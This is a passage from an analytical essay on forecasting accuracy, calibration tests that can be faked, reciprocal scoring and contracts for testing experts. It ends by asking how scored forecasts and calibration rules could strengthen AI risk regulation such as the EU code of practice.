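| | Forecasts in a question's first week | Forecasts in its last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.22 |
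| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.19 |

For people working alone, the lesson reduced error by about 9% in the first week and 6% in the last. Waiting for more news helped much more. Untrained people working alone reduced their error by 30% between the first week and the last. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that the training, which took less than an hour, improved scores by 6 to 11% over all four years of the tournament. In the last year, trained forecasters did better when they said they had based a forecast on comparable past cases, which forecasters of extinction lack.

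In the second year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, the first superforecasters, into teams of their own. They scored 0.25 in the first week of a question, compared with 0.40 for ordinary trained teams (lower is better). But the researchers had chosen these people for their earlier success, not at random. They also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of their advantage came from working together.

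The results on training and teams are also disputed. Participants could choose which questions to answer and when, so some may have looked skilful because they picked easy questions and answered late. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data with a statistical model that separates ability from these choices. The benefits of training and teamwork mostly shrank or vanished, and some reversed.

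Mellers and colleagues had already allowed for part of this problem. They compared each forecast only with others on the same question, and the benefits remained after they adjusted for how early people forecast and how often they updated. But someone who answers only questions about a country they know well would still have an advantage. In a proposal for a joint experiment, *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Barbara Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing well is itself a skill. She suggests that both sides settle this by having everyone answer the same questions in the same period.

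Training did not help people foresee one rare event. The question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone in the last four months of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual frequency of such clashes, and sensibly lowered their figure as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

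### Ten and twenty-five years ahead

The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and never for much more than a year, so the experiments can't show whether training improves forecasts for 2050. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many old forecasts were too vague to score, so they provide little help.

A small exception comes from questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers 25 years later. Forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast whether various borders would change. The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale and the part of each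 score due to poor calibration.

| | Brier score | Part due to poor calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.057 | 0.003 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 |
| Borders: others | 0.092 | 0.002 |

The specialists in nuclear weapons did better than the others, even over 25 years, so some long-range forecasting is possible. The specialists in borders had no such advantage. But the study included only 15 nuclear specialists, and its answer form had no options between 0 and 10%. Tetlock and colleagues told people to round smaller probabilities down, and 65% of all answers were zero. Respondents could not have entered most published estimates of extinction risk on such a form.

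The last column shows that all four groups were almost perfectly calibrated, so a requirement that checked only calibration would have rated the nuclear specialists and everyone else the same. The specialists did better because they gave higher probabilities to the countries that went on to test weapons, which calibration doesn't measure.

### How many quiet years it takes

An auditor who wants to check small probabilities needs a very long record. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 5% chance. Every time a disaster fails to happen, the first forecaster had given that result a 99% chance and the second a 95% chance. The evidence shifts towards the first by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or 1.042. After *n* questions on which nothing happens, the odds in the first forecaster's favour are

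(0.99 / 0.95)ⁿ

for a reader who began undecided. To reach odds of 20 to 1, which correspond to 95% confidence, the auditor needs

*n* = ln 20 / ln(0.99 / 0.95) ≈ 73

where ln is the natural logarithm. The same calculation gives the other figures here.

| Forecasts compared | Quiet questions needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1% and 20% | 14 |
| 1% and 5% | 73 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 331 |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | 3,327 |

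With one question a year about a single hazard, each question in the table takes a year. Asking every month doesn't shorten the wait, because each month carries about a twelfth of the year's risk and so provides about a twelfth of the evidence. The wait may also be longer than the table suggests. Even if 1% is the right figure, there is less than an even chance that 73 questions in a row will pass without a disaster. One disaster would cut the odds in favour of the 1% forecaster to a fifth of what they were, and it would take another 39 questions without a disaster to restore them.

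Pooling forecasts about many hazards tests calibration sooner, but it measures a forecaster's general skill, not their accuracy about any one danger. The hazards must also be unrelated to one another, and most AI risks are related.

The choice of scoring rule matters for very small probabilities. If a disaster happens, the Brier score penalises a forecast of 1% by 0.980 and a forecast of 0.1% by 0.998, which is almost the same. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalises the same two forecasts by 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of zero infinitely. Tetlock and colleagues had to treat every answer of zero as 1% before they could use the logarithmic score.

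Auditors can check whether a person's forecasts are consistent before any outcomes are known. If they aren't, at least one must be wrong, though consistent forecasts can be wrong too. For example, if the risk of nuclear war is 1% in every year, independently of other years, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%. Christiano's September 2026 figures of 4% over one year and 15% over three are consistent. A constant 4% a year would compound to 11.5% over three years, so his figures imply that the risk rises to an average of about 6% a year over the last two.

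### Passing without knowing anything

A calibration test would not be hard to pass even with an endless record. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, give an example in which each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before, and in the long run it rains on half of all days. The table compares four forecasters by their calibration and their average Brier score (on a 0-to-1 scale).

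| Forecast of rain | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% after a wet day, 20% after a dry one | Yes | 0.16 |
| 100% after a wet day, 0% after a dry one | No | 0.20 |
| 60% or 40%, only loosely based on the day before | Yes | 0.24 |
| Always 50% | Yes | 0.25 |

The forecaster who always states the base rate passes the calibration test without looking outside, but the one who says only 100% or 0% fails despite using the evidence better than two of the forecasters who pass.

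To use this trick, a forecaster has to know at least how often it rains. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing even that. Their method chooses forecasts partly at random, and the forecasts will be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather.

A forecaster needs randomness to guarantee calibration. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, an adversary who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be badly wrong. The adversary can't do this if it has to choose the weather before the forecaster tosses a coin to settle the forecast.

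A year later, Foster published a simpler method that shows why this works. Suppose a forecaster must give the chance of rain in multiples of 10%. So far she has said 40% on 100 days and 50% on another 100, and it rained on 45 days in each group. Her 40% forecasts were too low by a total of five rainy days and her 50% forecasts were too high by five, so her total error is ten. For her next forecast, she tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%.

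If it rains, saying 50% reduces her total error to 9.5 days and saying 40% raises it to 10.6. If it stays dry, saying 50% raises it to 10.5 and saying 40% reduces it to 9.6. The average is 10.05 in both cases, so her expected error rises by only a twentieth of a day. Over a long record, she will therefore be wrong by no more than about five percentage points on average. With steps of one percentage point instead of ten, the error would be about a tenth as large.

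She can always find two such neighbouring forecasts, unless one of her forecasts is already exactly right. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so her errors must change direction somewhere in between. If the two errors differ in size, she weights the coin to balance them.

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem goes far beyond calibration. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) sets out the argument for any test that looks only at a finite series of forecasts and outcomes. It treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew the probabilities by which nature chooses outcomes, she could report them, and a fair test would pass her with, say, 95% probability. So for every plan nature might have, she has a reply that passes 95% of the time. The minimax theorem, a result about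 such games, then implies that she has one random strategy that passes almost 95% of the time against every plan, and she can use it without knowing nature's probabilities.

Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni later extended the result to tests with no fixed end date, and Eran Shmaya extended it to infinite records. But the general argument proves only that a strategy for passing the test exists and gives no way to find it. For calibration tests, anyone can use Foster's method, but it needs hundreds of outcomes. Someone forecasting a catastrophe doesn't need it, because so few disasters are on record that a forecaster who gives the same low probability every year will usually pass.

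### Tests and contracts that resist faking

The theorems apply to a tester who examines one expert, gives a pass-or-fail verdict, and looks only at forecasts the expert actually made. Changing any of these conditions can help.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, ask the expert for a complete theory in advance, including the forecasts the expert would make after every possible sequence of events, even those that won't occur. The tester uses this information to choose which sequences would count against the theory. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass, but someone who fakes expertise by inventing theories at random will fail on some sequences, whatever random method they use.

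The set of those sequences is large in a technical, topological sense, but it may still be very unlikely that any of them occurs. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that if the truth is on a finite list of possibilities, a faker who knows the list can almost always pass. The proof therefore shows that not every fair test can be faked, but it doesn't give regulators a test they could use. It does support asking for conditional forecasts, since forecasters who have to say in advance how each kind of evidence would change their estimate have less room to improvise.

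A tester can also try to deter ignorant people. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, study a contract that pays an expert a fixed fee for naming the outcome they think least likely, with a penalty if that outcome occurs. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, the fee is $45 and the penalty is $100. Someone who thinks the outcomes equally likely expects to lose $5 and should refuse. An expert who is just as unsure, but can run a pilot study, might cut the chance of paying the penalty from 50% to 37.5%, and so expect to make $7.50, less the cost of the study.

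The contract works because it rewards the ability to find things out. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if experts couldn't learn anything new, every contract that all experts would accept would also attract every charlatan. Even with learning, no contract can deter all charlatans. A charlatan who is wrongly confident that an outcome has only a 30% chance would expect to make $15 and would sign. The contract deters people who know they are ignorant, but they probably cause less trouble than people who don't realize they are.

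Making experts compete may work better. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) proposes a contract that pays each of two experts the difference between their scores plus a small bonus. An expert who knows the true probabilities expects to gain, whatever the rival forecasts. An ignorant expert risks facing a better-informed rival. The method works even if the experts forecast only one event, but the proof assumes that ignorant experts consider only the worst case. If two ignorant experts give identical forecasts, both collect the bonus, so the contract pays them for repeating their field's consensus.

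For most purposes, a proper score and a comparison forecaster are enough. In the rain example, the person who always said 50% was calibrated, but an auditor who compared scores would quickly see that the honest forecaster knew more. This remedy also needs events to score, so it can't shorten the 331 years.

### Calibrated persuasion

A well-informed expert can also mislead people while remaining calibrated. Jain and Perchet, in work first presented in 2024, model an expert who knows the true probabilities and wants to influence a decision-maker. The decision-maker trusts the expert's forecasts as long as they pass a calibration test and punishes the expert heavily if they fail. Jain and Perchet show that the expert can hide differences in risk by giving different cases the same forecast, but each forecast must still equal the average risk of the cases that receive it.

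Suppose a regulator stops any AI model that an expert says has at least a 5% chance of causing serious harm. The expert knows that, of 100 models, 20 have a 10% chance and 80 have a 1% chance. If the expert reported these chances honestly, the regulator would stop 20 models. An expert who wanted to slow the industry could group the 20 dangerous models with 25 safer ones and forecast 5% for each, which is the group's average. The regulator would then stop 45. An expert who wanted to protect the industry could forecast the overall average of 2.8% for all 100 models, and the regulator would stop none.

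All three experts would be calibrated over a long record. Calibration prevents the alarmed expert from getting every model stopped, because the average risk across all 100 models is too low to justify it, but in this example it does not limit the reassuring expert, who can keep every dangerous model on the market. A regulator could catch both by reading the evidence for each model, or by comparing scores, since an honest rival would score better than either.

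### Paying forecasters to predict each other

The 2022 tournament on extinction rewarded people for predicting one another's answers to its long-range questions, a method called reciprocal scoring. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide good forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to try to answer accurately, the best way to match them is to do the same.

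They tested this on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. Some could win $100 for accuracy, others could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery. The table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average.

| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 |
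| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

Paying participants to match the panel worked almost as well as paying them for accuracy, although it did slightly worse on a second measure that accounted for their stated uncertainty. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize on questions that would resolve within weeks, so the estimates participants tried to match were tied to real events. When two groups predict each other's estimates of extinction by 2100, neither group's estimates are tied to real events in this way, so the experiment offers little support for using the method on such questions.

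Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can win without doing any research. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers agree. They can win by doing serious research and all answering 500 million, or by all answering zero. If everyone knows that Anna always does the research, Bob and Charlie have to do it too to match her answer, so Karger and colleagues recommend recruiting people who care about their reputations.

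Conscientious forecasters can still have a reason to hide what they think. In the mathematical model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight *α* and about matching the others with weight *π*. The best answer is

(*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected answer of the others) / (*α* + *π*)

The model assumes that forecasters expect the others to agree with them on average. Their own estimate then matches the one they expect from the others, so they have no reason to hide it. People who disagree about AI don't expect such agreement. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, expects the others to say 2% and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth should answer 4%. A larger prize would pull the answer closer to 2%.

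Karger and colleagues reply that private information is rare in large groups. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them will miss it is only 0.5%. But the main disagreements about AI are over how to interpret arguments that everyone has read. A forecaster who finds an unpopular argument convincing loses money by saying so, whether that argument makes AI seem more dangerous or less.

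Reciprocal scoring is therefore better at measuring what careful people expect other careful people to think. It can help show, for instance, whether worried and unworried forecasters understand each other. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using it alongside ordinary scores to judge explanations and policies as well as probabilities. To limit pressure towards consensus, organisers could also collect each person's own estimate, anonymously and without payment, and publish it alongside the reciprocal forecast.

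### What a calibration rule could add to AI regulation

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess several risks, including loss of control and help with making biological weapons. They must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but may do so in words instead of numbers. Amodei's plan would make such assessments compulsory under American law.

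A calibration rule could require a numerical probability beside each word such as "unlikely", but no one could verify the numbers for catastrophes. Even if ten companies each forecast the risk of one catastrophe every year, and the ten risks were unrelated, it would take 33 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour an annual risk of 0.1% over 1% by 20 to 1.

Scoring would be much more useful for the smaller claims that an assessment rests on. A company could forecast whether outside testers will get past a model's safeguards within 60 days, or whether the model will attempt to copy itself in a specified test. The European code also calls for companies to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, and a regulator can score those capability forecasts. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between models is close to the 102 days that the Good Judgment Project's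 questions stayed open, so it would suit the kind of forecast that training is known to improve.

Such forecasts would soon expose an overconfident company. Suppose that for each of 20 separate tests, it forecasts a 5% chance that outside testers will find a serious flaw, and they find serious flaws in four tests. If the true chance were 5% each time, the probability of four or more such results would be only 1.6%. If it were 20%, four or more would be more likely than not.

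The regulator should write the questions and make every company answer all of them by the same date. Otherwise companies could pick easy questions and answer late, behaviour that Hauenstein and colleagues think distorted the tournament. Outsiders should do the testing, because a company that forecasts a flaw can make the forecast come true by leaving the flaw in place. A company could also stay calibrated by giving every model the same average figure, which would conceal which ones were dangerous, so the regulator should compare companies' scores with those of an independent forecaster. Cheap AI forecasts now make this practical.

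A good record on these questions would show that a company understands its own products. It probably wouldn't make the company's estimate of extinction risk more believable, because forecasters' short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament was only weakly related to their views on long-range risk.

### Penalties and justified warnings

A calibration rule needs consequences, and the wrong ones would discourage people from giving warnings that they ought to give. Suppose an expert can either sound an alarm or keep quiet, and pays a penalty *F* for a false alarm and *M* for a miss. If the chance of disaster is *p*, sounding the alarm costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and silence costs *pM*. The expert should speak only if *p* is greater than

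*F* / (*F* + *M*)

With equal penalties, this threshold is 50%. Yet a $1 precaution against a $50 loss is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 2%. To get experts to warn at 2%, a regulator would have to punish misses 49 times as heavily as false alarms. No one could be punished for failing to warn of human extinction, so any punishment for a false alarm would give experts a reason never to warn of it. Punishing only misses would encourage experts to warn about everything.

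A proper scoring rule avoids the threshold by letting the expert say 5% instead of choosing between alarm and silence. If nothing happens, the Brier penalty for that forecast is only 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1. The danger returns when an employer or regulator promotes whoever has the best score so far. If the true risk is 5% a year, there is a 60% chance of ten years without a disaster, after which a colleague who said 0.1% every year will be ahead. This is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse, and an ambitious expert would respond by reporting a lower risk than they believe.

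Requiring scored forecasts in a company's official risk assessment is reasonable, since the company has the staff to make them and much to gain from being believed. An employee who resigns in alarm usually has no forecasting record, and a rule that ignored everyone without one would dismiss warnings from people like Coxon just when they had something new to report. Much of what such people know isn't a forecast anyway. A regulator can check an employee's claim that a company skipped a safety test without knowing how well calibrated the employee is.
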